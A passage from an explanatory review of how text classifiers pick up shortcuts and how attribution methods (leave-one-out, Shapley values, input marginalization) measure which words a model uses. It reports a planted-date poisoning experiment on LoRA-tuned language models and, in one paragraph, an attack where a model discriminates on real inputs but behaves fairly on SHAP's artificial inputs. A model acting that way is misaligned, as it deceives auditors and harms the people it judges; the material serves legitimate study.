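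(a − b)·(a + b) / 2 = (|a|² − |b|²) / 2.

When the language shifts the activity more than the presence of code does, the score is positive and the probe classifies by language. For probes, the measured shifts predicted the strengths well.

They predicted the strengths for fine-tuning much less well. The two rankings of the 37 features had a correlation of only 0.63, so a probe isn't a reliable guide to what a fine-tuned classifier will use. Lovering and colleagues let the whole network change while they measured extractability, so their measure is closer to fine-tuning than to probing.

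When features were of similar strength, chance played a large part in which one the model used. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model used, as one would expect if the data don't determine which feature to use. How the features were paired could also matter. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones learned to recognize mood, but a model trained with the moods swapped learned to recognize confidence.

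Extra training data helped steer which feature the model used. When the researchers added a third combination, labeled by the weaker feature, the model also classified the fourth combination by that feature in 69% of cases. When they added only some counterexamples, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. This is another reason why a percentage such as "99.5% of the pairs with this word" is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

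Most of the 37 features are properties of a whole passage, such as its language, its tone or whether it is in capital letters. Only a few depend on a single word, including the planted word "walnut" and the made-up word "vornetic". The 92.4% success rate is therefore weak evidence about cases where two ordinary words in a review compete. The details are also somewhat uncertain, because AI systems wrote the passages and most of the code, and the researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, though they gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

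### Planting a word in the training data

Suitable words are hard to find in natural data, but researchers can plant one instead. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a date such as "2014-09-25" at a random place in every negative film review in a training set of 25,000 reviews. They then fine-tuned a language model with LoRA, a popular method that saves computation by training only a small set of numbers added to the network.

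All 25,000 test reviews, positive and negative, contained a planted date. The model trained with dates in its negative reviews labeled 24,686 of them negative, while the one trained with dates in its positive reviews labeled 24,488 positive. A model trained without planted dates split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997. The test reviews expressed the same opinions in each case, so the date, which carries no opinion, must have outweighed the rest of the text.

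The association was extreme, though, because the date occurred in every review of one class and in none of the other. A model could therefore classify the training data perfectly from the date alone. Even if only half of the positive reviews contain a date, the date's z-score is 79, higher than that of "nobody" in SNLI. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked four ordinary data sets, including the film reviews, and found few or no words that came close to determining the label alone. The experiment shows that a model can learn a nearly perfect association, but most natural associations are far weaker.

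They also planted dates in only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the reviews in one class. They then compared the model's accuracy on unchanged test reviews with its accuracy on reviews given dates in the same way as the training data, so that a date always pointed to the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points the dates added to accuracy when they made up 10% of the words in half of the reviews in one class. A higher LoRA *rank* adds more numbers to train.

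| Model | Parameters | Gain at rank 1 | Gain at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 |
| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 |
| OpenELM-3B | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Llama-3-8B may have relied heavily on the dates even though they raised its accuracy by only 0.85 points. Accuracy here is the average for the two classes. A model that used only dates would score 50% on the unchanged reviews and 75% on the others, so the largest possible gain is 25 points, and the smallest model came close to that at rank 1. But if a model already classifies 96% of unchanged reviews correctly, adding dates to half of one class can correct at most half of the 4% it gets wrong in that class, which raises the average by 1 point. Putting dates into reviews of both classes, as in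 the first experiment, would show whether Llama-3-8B relied on them heavily.

How a model learns also affects how much it uses a planted word. When half of the reviews in one class contained a single country name, Arctic-embed-l gained 0.67 points at rank 1 and 3.00 at rank 64, the opposite of the pattern with many dates. The problem remained under ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, with gains of 1.46 to 14.79 points. A later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), tested *in-context learning*, where a model sees labeled examples in its prompt without being trained. The thesis planted misleading marks in the examples shown to models that handle both images and text, and the models did not pick up the shortcut.

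## How word frequency and unnatural inputs distort sensitivity analysis

A word's frequency can affect sensitivity analysis when researchers choose which texts to test, when they combine the results, and when they replace the words they remove. In principle, frequency should not matter. If deleting "great" lowers a classifier's output for a review from 0.9 to 0.1, the drop is equally large whether the word appears in half of all reviews or in one in a thousand.

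### Rare words can escape testing

Leave-one-out and similar methods score only the words in the texts that someone chooses to explain. Each explanation takes many runs of the model, so samples are often small. Li and Ting, for example, explained 100 predictions per data set. If a share μ of all texts contains a word, a random sample of n texts misses that word with probability (1 − μ)^n.

"Gay" occurs in 868 (0.54%) of the 159,686 online comments that Zhang and colleagues tabulated. A random sample of 100 comments has a 58% chance of not including the word, and a sample of 500 would include about three comments with it. More than half of the comments with "gay" are labeled "toxic", and many of those probably contain insults that would keep a filter's score high even without "gay". An auditor with 500 comments could easily have only one in which deleting the word might show whether the filter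 uses it.

The auditor can instead write test sentences for a list of words chosen beforehand, as Dixon and colleagues did. Word frequency then no longer determines which words get tested, but the list may leave out a word that matters.

### Averages favor common words

To find the words that matter most overall, researchers often average the absolute values of each word's scores over many texts. Chen and colleagues ranked 1,000 genes this way, using Shapley values. For a model that adds up one weight per word, a short calculation shows how a word's frequency affects its rank.

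As before, a word's interventional Shapley value in this model is β(x − μ), where β is the word's weight and x is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it does not.

- In a share μ of the texts, the word is present and scores β(1 − μ).
- In the remaining share, 1 − μ, the word is absent and scores −βμ.

Averaging the sizes of these scores over all texts gives

μ × |β|(1 − μ) + (1 − μ) × |β|μ = 2|β|μ(1 − μ).

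The factor μ(1 − μ) is largest when half of the texts contain the word, and it approaches zero for very rare and very common words. The table compares three words.

| Weight | Share of texts with the word | Shapley value where present | Average size over all texts | Leave-one-out score where present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.990 | 0.020 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.040 | 0.078 | 2 |

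When words are ranked by the average size of their scores, the word with a weight of 0.1 ranks above the rare word with a weight of 2. The rare word would have to appear in about 1.3% of texts to rank equally. The word that appears in 98% of texts scores only 0.04 where it is present, less than the weak word's 0.05, although deleting the common word changes the output 20 times as much.

The average size is useful for measuring how much a word influences outputs over a whole corpus. A company could use it to decide which words its model can do without. But it is a poor guide to whether the model uses a word, or how strongly. Suppose a toxicity filter adds 2 to the log-odds of "toxic" whenever a comment contains a certain word that is about as rare as "gay". Adding the word to a comment with a toxicity probability of 10% would raise the probability to 45%. The word's average of 0.020 is accurate,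 but it doesn't show this large effect on a small number of people.

The value β(x − μ) for a single text also has a practical use. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loan records to predict whether applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and, starting from the top, replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional values than with conditional ones. This is expected because setting a feature to its average changes the output of such a model by exactly β(x − μ).

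To measure how strongly the model responds to a word, an auditor can average the word's leave-one-out scores over only the texts that contain it. For the three words in the table, these averages equal the weights of 2, 0.1 and 2. If the averages also include texts without the word as zeros, they become 0.01, 0.05 and 1.96, and word frequency affects the ranking again.

### Replacements drawn by overall frequency

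Interventional Shapley values are calculated by filling in missing words regardless of context. So when "performances" is kept from an invented review, half of the test inputs contain "performances" without "great", while only a fifth of the real reviews containing "performances" lack "great". This doesn't affect the invented model, which follows a fixed rule, but a real model may have had little training on the rarer combination.

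Replacing a single token with one drawn according to overall frequency causes more trouble, because the most frequent tokens are punctuation marks and words like "the" and "of". For "The performances were excellent", the method would produce "The performances were of" far more often than "The performances were dull". Kim and colleagues tried this with a BERT classifier of film reviews, using word frequencies from the training data. They found the explanations slightly clearer than when every token in the vocabulary was equally likely, but still misleading. They got better results with replacements that fit the context. They judged the explanations by looking at example sentences, so the comparison is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

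A blank is an extreme case because it usually doesn't occur in the classifier's training data at all. Kim and colleagues compared replacing a word with the padding token to their own method, which uses replacements that fit the context. Over 500 explanations, words that people had rated as neutral scored 0.175 on average with the padding token and 0.053 with Kim and colleagues' method. The higher score suggests that the padding token itself disturbed the classifier, but doesn't prove it, because a classifier can rely on words that people consider neutral, such as a director's name.

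Unnatural inputs can also determine which word gets credit for a prediction. Suppose again that "great" and "performances" always occur together, so that at least five models fit the training reviews equally well. In a review with both words, the interventional Shapley values are 0.4 for "great" and 0 for "performances" if the model uses only "great". They are 0 and 0.4 if it uses only "performances", and 0.2 each for the other three models. The scores differ between models only because the models treat reviews with only one of the two words differently, and such reviews never occur in the training data.

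### Why the random seed can affect an explanation

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when someone replaces part of a trained model's input and the output changes, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. They therefore reject the usual form of the objection to unnatural inputs, which is that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strange new text caused a drop in the output. They add that the model might have responded differently if its training data had included such inputs, but it would then have been a different model.

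Hase and colleagues' own objection is that an explanation can be *socially misaligned*, meaning that it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned about the words from its training data. For an unfamiliar input, however, the output may depend heavily on the *random seed*, a number that determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. It may also depend heavily on the *model prior*, the tendencies that a network has because of its design and settings rather than its training examples.

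One example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, sensitivity analysis replaces the word with the mask token. The altered input is then the same for every word, so each score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask token. The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, so the model can't have learned its output for that token from the dictionary.

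Suppose that two training runs differ only in their random seed. Both models output 0.95 for "superb" and 0.5 for "table", but one outputs 0.5 for the mask token and the other outputs 0.9. The first model gives "superb" a score of 0.45 and "table" a score of 0. The second gives "superb" 0.05 and "table" −0.4, which makes "table" look like a strong sign of a negative label, even though both models give the same output for each word.

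### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues measured how badly different ways of removing words disturb a classifier. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on sentences from film reviews, using ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five methods:

| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | the original text, with an instruction to the network to ignore the removed tokens |
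| Mask token | a text with the mask token in place of each removed token |
| Deletion | a shorter text |
| Zero vector | a text with zeros in place of the numbers for each removed token |
| Marginalization | texts in which a language model has filled the gaps, with the outputs averaged |

A classifier should lose some accuracy when words are missing. But if two methods remove the same share of tokens and one lowers accuracy more, the researchers take the extra loss as a sign that this method produces inputs further from the training data.

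The attention mask and the mask token did the least damage. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points with BERT and 5.48 with RoBERTa. On film reviews, the largest gaps were 2.42 points with BERT and 4.72 with RoBERTa. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token.

Marginalization was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising for a method meant to keep inputs natural. This may be partly because accuracy is an imperfect measure of naturalness. When a language model fills in 80% of a review, it can produce fluent text with the opposite opinion, and the classifier is then counted as wrong even if it classifies the new text correctly. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers used the majority prediction over ten random sets of removed tokens for the other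 methods but only one set for marginalization, which is slow.

The damage also depends on how much of the text is removed. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. The results for 80% removal therefore apply more to methods like LIME and SHAP, which remove many words at once, than to leave-one-out.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues propose making the altered inputs familiar to the classifier through *counterfactual training*. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text that keeps the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the share chosen at random.

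They trained ten BERT models on SNLI for each removal method except marginalization, which was too slow. When tokens were missing, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. The differences between the removal methods almost disappeared, although accuracy was still 2.23 points higher with the attention mask than with the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were missing. Across six data sets, accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the largest fall was from 58.81% to 57.35%. The result supports Rozenfeld's view that bad extrapolation is a practical problem.

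A model that learns from many copies of reviews with words hidden should learn how often each label goes with the words that remain, so a copy can keep the label "positive" even after losing all its praise. In the invented corpus, the best output is 0.74 for a review in which only "performances" is visible and 0.5 for one in which every word is hidden. A well-trained model would therefore respond to "performances" when "great" is hidden, even though it could ignore the word in complete reviews. Explanations that hide many words would then give "performances" some credit, much as conditional Shapley values do. Counterfactual training makes the outputs depend more on the data, but the data include the associations between words.

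The training also changed explanations' scores on two widely used tests. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the classifier receives only the words the explanation ranks highest. Lower is better, because those words should be enough for the prediction. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those words are missing, so higher is better. Hase and colleagues calculated each measure for several numbers of top-ranked words and averaged the results, using 500 texts per data set and ten models of each kind.

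The table shows results for LIME and two methods that search directly for the words with the best score. *Random search* tries random sets of words. *Parallel local search* starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps words, keeping each change that improves the score. BoolQ is a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. All numbers are percentage points.

| Data set and method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
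|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SNLI, parallel local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.15 | −1.56 | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| BoolQ, parallel local search | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |

On SNLI, random search could find a few words that made an ordinary classifier slightly more confident than the complete text did. But after counterfactual training, confidence fell by 15.38 points when only the best words found by the search remained. Counterfactual training also lowered comprehensiveness on every data set, by as much as 24.16 points for random search, while sufficiency changed much less outside SNLI. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push the output close to 0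 or 1. They warn against preferring ordinary models because those models seem easier to explain.

These results are good evidence that unfamiliar inputs can inflate the scores of explanations. They don't show how much of the inflation comes from the random seed, because they compare two kinds of training, not explanations from different seeds. Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, but it optimizes the same scores that the researchers used to judge it. Its success shows that it searches well, but not that it finds the words the model uses on complete texts.

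### Explaining the model that is in use

If a model relies on a word because of its random seed, that still counts as reliance. For example, a toxicity filter that penalizes a name puts people with that name at a disadvantage, even if it learned to do so by chance.

The replacement certainly caused the drop, but it both removed "table" and added a mask token, and the drop measures the two effects together. In the example with two seeds, the score of −0.4 reflects the second model's response to the mask token. Trying several replacements can help separate the effects. If "table" scores −0.4 with the mask token but close to zero with "chair", "lamp" and "window", the mask token is the likely cause.

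Someone can also exploit unnatural inputs to hide what a model relies on. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers in which a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanation makes the model look fair. The numbers in the explanation are true outputs of the model, but they don't show how it treats real people.

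Retraining avoids some of these problems but produces a different model to explain. Counterfactual training therefore helps an auditor only if developers deploy the retrained model.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) suggests that explaining one model by testing another is risky, especially for single words. It deleted parts of the input to large language models and checked whether the same deletions mattered to each model. The median agreement was 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words. These were separate models, so an ordinary classifier and its retrained version may agree more closely.

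### Models trained to accept blanks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, suggest that developers prepare a model for testing before they put it into use. Their *masked fine-tuning* leaves half of the texts in each training batch complete and, in the other half, replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with the mask token. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 data sets and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although the models needed somewhat longer training. On some artificial reasoning tasks, the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly.

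One of their tests suggests that ordinary training leaves a model unprepared for masked tokens. When every token is masked, a classifier should do at least as well as one that always chooses the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that after ordinary training, but not after masked fine-tuning. In a statistical test of the network's internal activity, masked texts consistently resembled the inputs the model had learned from only after masked fine-tuning. This second test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar.

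Madsen and colleagues then used the models to compare explanations. They masked the words that an explanation ranked highest, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this until every word was masked. If an explanation is faithful, this should lower accuracy faster than masking words at random. The table shows roughly how many percentage points lower accuracy on film reviews was, on average, than with random masking. A signed version of an explanation separates words that support the predicted label from words that count against it.

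| Method | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | | 12.2 |

Leave-one-out did well, but the test favors it because both the method and the test mask words. Beam search tries many orders of masking the words and directly searches for the one that does best on the test. Signs also strongly affect the results, because masking only the words that support a label can push the model toward the opposite label, which lowers accuracy further than removing all the evidence would. Leave-one-out led integrated gradients by about 20 points with signs, but by only about 3 without them.

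The researchers could not directly show that masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful, because that would require running the same test on ordinary models, where they consider it invalid. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) supports the general approach. It argues that developers should design models so that people can measure the faithfulness of explanations, and that this need not make predictions worse.

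### Large language models

Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, most large language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, so they may never have been trained on a mask token. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They had trained one to classify film reviews, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions.

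A text counted as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than it assigned to 99% of unaltered reviews. The table shows the share of altered reviews that met this criterion. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which words to replace.

| Replacement | Version trained on film reviews | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
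| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Words written by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The low numbers for the trained classifier don't establish that it classifies masked reviews sensibly. Training a model only to output labels can weaken its ability to tell normal text from odd text, so it may assign ordinary likelihoods to masked reviews regardless. For the instruction-following version, the choice of replacement also affected which explanation method seemed most faithful. The rankings agreed well when other language models wrote the replacements, but poorly among the other replacement methods. For this version, no explanation method consistently beat a random choice of words on a set of news articles.

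Researchers still disagree about whether replacing words with blanks is harmless. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) changes "He is a green hand" to "He is a [MASK] hand" and describes this as introducing no out-of-distribution artifacts. The results for Gemma are a strong reason to check that assumption separately for each model.

*ICE* (2026) found that replacing words with natural text instead of deleting them can reverse a conclusion. On a version of SNLI, explanations of Llama 3.2 based on attention (the network's internal weighting of tokens) had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with natural replacements. On long film reviews, the win rate for the same model was lower with deletion (71.3%) than with natural replacements (91.8%). The paper suggests that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text. The result of an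 evaluation that uses only one of these methods may therefore depend as much on the method as on the quality of the explanation.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) correct the outputs of models that can't be retrained. They found that blanking out parts of an input can push predictions toward one label. For example, a classifier of brain scans switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumor was still visible. Their correction replaces the model's raw scores for the labels, z, with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that predictions for altered inputs match those for the originals as closely as possible. With two labels, this requires fitting only six numbers. The correction reduced the bias in tests on images, tables and medical questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, often at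 least as much as retraining did.

The correction can fix a general tilt toward one label, but not every odd response. It depends only on the model's scores for the labels, so two altered texts with the same scores get the same correction, even if one text's scores reflect the loss of a word and the other's reflect a confusing blank. It is also designed to keep the original prediction when words are missing. If the missing word was the reason for the prediction, the output should change, and a strong correction could understate that change.

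Another option is to replace each token with others that have similar numerical representations, rather than with a blank. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) do this in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so they collect several answers to the original question and to each altered version. They then test whether the answers to the original differ more from the answers to an altered version than from each other. In one example, they find that a model's legal advice depends on a person's name, which should be irrelevant.

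Replacing a token with a similar one keeps the text close to normal but limits what the test can find. Swapping one name for another is a good way to check whether a model responds to names. But replacing "excellent" with "superb" may leave the output unchanged even if the model relies heavily on words of praise, because both words are evidence for the same label.

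## Do distribution-based explanations name the words the model uses?

An explanation can avoid unnatural inputs and still credit the wrong words. The invented film-review model makes this easy to check because it uses "great" and ignores "performances". The table shows how five methods score the two words in a review that contains both. In the original corpus, 80% of the reviews with either word also contain the other. The last two columns are for a corpus in which that share is 99% and each word still appears in half of the reviews. The DFAX scores come from the simple version that counts reviews with and without a word.

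| Method | "great" (80%) | "performances" (80%) | "great" (99%) | "performances" (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| DFAX | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Input marginalization | 0.16 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

The model and the scores from leave-one-out and interventional Shapley values are the same in both corpora. The other three methods depend on how often the words occur together, and they err in opposite directions.

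Conditional Shapley values and DFAX credit "performances", which the model ignores. The more often "performances" occurs with the word the model uses, the more credit it gets. At 99% co-occurrence, the two words' conditional Shapley values are so close that an auditor could hardly tell which word the model uses.

Input marginalization scores "great" too low, even though the classifier uses the word. The scores in the table are differences in probability. With "great" blanked out of a review that contains "performances", a good language model restores it 80% of the time. The classifier's average output is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the score is only 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16. If the language model restores "great" 99% of the time, the score falls to 0.008. On the log-odds scale that Kim and colleagues use, the two scores are 1.66 and 0.12, compared with 6.34 for removing the word outright.

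For this model, the score of "great" is 0.8 × (1 − q), where q is the probability of "great" given the rest of the review. In a review with "great" but without "performances", q is 20% and the score is 0.64. That is four times the score in a review with both words, although deleting "great" has the same effect on both reviews.

Input marginalization can still give an auditor useful evidence. It assigns a score of zero to any word that the classifier ignores, because replacing that word never changes the output. A score well away from zero therefore means that the classifier relies on the word, though a score near zero may only mean that the word was easy to guess.

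DFAX can also miss a word that the model uses. One example is a model that correctly classifies every review in the second invented corpus, which contains "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". "Not" appears in 100 of the 500 reviews classified as positive and in 100 of the 500 classified as negative, so its DFAX score is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Like the z-score, DFAX scores each word separately. The conditional Shapley value of "not" in a "not good" review is −0.4, because adding "not" to "good" lowers the expected output from 0.8 to 0.

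### How an unused word earns credit

Rozenfeld gives a formula for the credit that conditional Shapley values assign to an unused feature. Suppose a model adds up two features with weights β1 and β2. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. For an input with values x1 and x2, the conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

φ1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2).

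If the model ignores the first feature, β1 is 0 and the feature's score is (ρ/2)β2x1, which is proportional to the correlation ρ. On this scale, each word in the invented corpus has a value of 1 when present, "great" has a weight of 0.4, and the correlation between the words is 0.6. The formula therefore gives "performances" a score of 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.12, as in the table.

The same formula can give zero to a feature that strongly affects the model's output, so a conditional value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. For example, if β1 is −2/3, β2 is 1, ρ is 0.8 and both features equal 1, then φ1 = −2/3 + 0.4 × (1 + 2/3) = 0. The feature's direct effect of −2/3 cancels the 2/3 it is credited with through the correlation.

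Rozenfeld also shows that, with two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of the scores under two incompatible causal assumptions. If "performances" causes "great", then "performances" gets 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24 and "great" gets the remaining 0.16. If "great" causes "performances", then "great" gets the whole 0.4. The averages are 0.12 for "performances" and 0.28 for "great". Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated.

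This is a strong argument against reading 0.12 as the effect of "performances" on the output. Supporters of conditional values can reply that the score measures the information the word gives about the output, but a word can give that information even if the model doesn't use it.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues showed the same effect with real data. They used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional Shapley value was zero, but its conditional Shapley value was nonzero, and the conditional scores of the other features shrank. The conditional scores of features the model uses therefore depend on which unused features the calculation includes.

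Chen and colleagues suggest that this could make conditional values useful for finding proxies, which are features that let a model infer a sensitive feature even after developers have removed it. They add that there are other ways to find proxies, such as checking directly which features are correlated with the sensitive one.

In the loan experiment, interventional values did much better at finding changes that lower an applicant's predicted risk. The experiment represents cases where people want to know about a particular model. An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the bank's model ignores won't help, even if the feature is correlated with defaults.

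In another experiment, conditional values did better. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They trained a linear model with Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero and tends to keep only a few features from each group of correlated ones. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

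The experiment counts crediting a gene as correct if the gene affected the simulated response, even if the Lasso model didn't use it. That standard suits a biologist looking for genes to study, but meeting it isn't evidence that conditional values find the features a model uses.

Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a training method that spreads weight over correlated features, also improved the interventional ranking. Elastic Net with interventional values recovered about as many of the genes as Lasso with conditional values. Tuning and training Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

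Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They think most uses of explainable AI call for explanations that are true to the model. An auditor who asks whether a toxicity filter uses the word "gay" is asking about the model, so interventional values fit the question better. Conditional values would suit someone who wants to know which words go with toxic comments. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance.

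People may also find explanations of the model easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several kinds of Shapley value for clarity and gave the highest rating to a version that fills in each missing feature separately, according to its overall frequency, although this version produces especially unrealistic inputs. These ratings don't measure how faithful the explanations are.

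### A test that favors its own replacement

The main evidence that input marginalization is faithful came from a variant of the deletion score, where lower is better. Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring words of a sentence one after another with words sampled from BERT's predictions, and stopped after 20% of the tokens. Across 700 sentences from film reviews, input marginalization scored 0.4972, compared with 0.5170 for replacing words with the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for replacing them with the padding token.

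They also checked the scores against people's ratings of single words. Across 100 sentences, an average of 72% of the words people had rated positive were among the ten highest-scoring, compared with 64% for the padding token. This is a lenient test, because ten words are about half of a typical sentence in this data set.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) repeated the evaluation and added simple deletion, a method the original comparison had left out. They suspected that the evaluation favored input marginalization because both use BERT to replace words, so they ran it twice, once with BERT's replacements and once with deletion. One data set was e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each label. Lower scores are better.

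| Data set and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Simple deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT replaces words | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT replaces words | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Input marginalization ranked first in every test that used BERT to replace words and last in both tests that deleted them, where simple deletion ranked first. The same reversal occurred on film reviews when RoBERTa supplied the replacements. The original result, which favored input marginalization, and the deletion tests are therefore both weak evidence about which method is more faithful.

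Pham and colleagues used a simplified version of the method that considers only BERT's ten most likely words. Its overall test results were close to those of the full version, but its scores for individual words had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the full version's. Their results for particular words may therefore not apply exactly to the original method.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem extends beyond BERT to an image classifier. The paper compared more than 15 attribution methods and varied what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

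They also proved that this happens even in a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes it in proportion to the weight alone. A test that uses zeros therefore gives higher scores to methods that score a feature by weight times value, such as integrated gradients, and a test that uses noise gives higher scores to methods that score it by weight. Neither result shows that one method describes the model better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar problem with breast scans. The same two methods always ranked highest in its deletion test, but which of them ranked first depended on what replaced the deleted parts of the scan.

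Picard and colleagues found that rankings were more stable with the insertion score, which is measured by putting features back instead of removing them. But they also found that 80% of the score came from images far from normal ones. They suggest that a method can score well by quickly making the image look normal again, which isn't the same as finding what the classifier uses in a normal image. This is another reason to be cautious about the high insertion scores that Li and Ting report for DFAX.

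Deletion tests use only the order of the scores, so they also can't detect some of the errors in the running example. All five methods rank "great" above "performances", so each would get the same deletion score for that review, including DFAX, which gives the unused word 0.6.

### Words that are easy to guess

The low score for "great" in the 99% corpus has close parallels in real text. When Pham and colleagues blanked out "hot" in the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave the word a probability of 0.9997, and "air" and "balloons" were almost as easy to guess. Input marginalization gave all three words scores near zero, although a person would use them to see that the sentence contradicts one about preparing cars for racing.

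BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time in film reviews, 60% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, a set of questions about long passages. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. If the original word has a weight of 0.81 in the average, the other words share the remaining 0.19, so the average output can differ from the original output by at most 0.19.

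This limit applies to differences in probability, not to the log-odds scores that Kim and colleagues proposed. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.999, and every replacement except the original word lowers the output to 0. If the original word has a weight of 0.81, the average output is 0.81 and the log-odds score is still 7.9. For a word as predictable as "hot", with a weight of 0.9997, the score is only about 0.4, so the problem is worst for words that the context makes nearly certain.

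Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should change an explanation that depends on the classifier. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero in all three trials. Across the film reviews, 62% of words changed sign under input marginalization and 71% under deletion. The average size of the change was 0.31 under input marginalization and 0.46 under deletion.

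Part of the difference in size is expected, because input marginalization gave smaller scores to begin with. The example of "hot" is more convincing, because the calculation keeps its score low for almost any classifier. Leaving the original word out of the average would remove this limit, but when BERT is nearly certain of the original word, every alternative is very unlikely, so the method would be using the unnatural texts it was meant to avoid.

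### Retraining and human highlights

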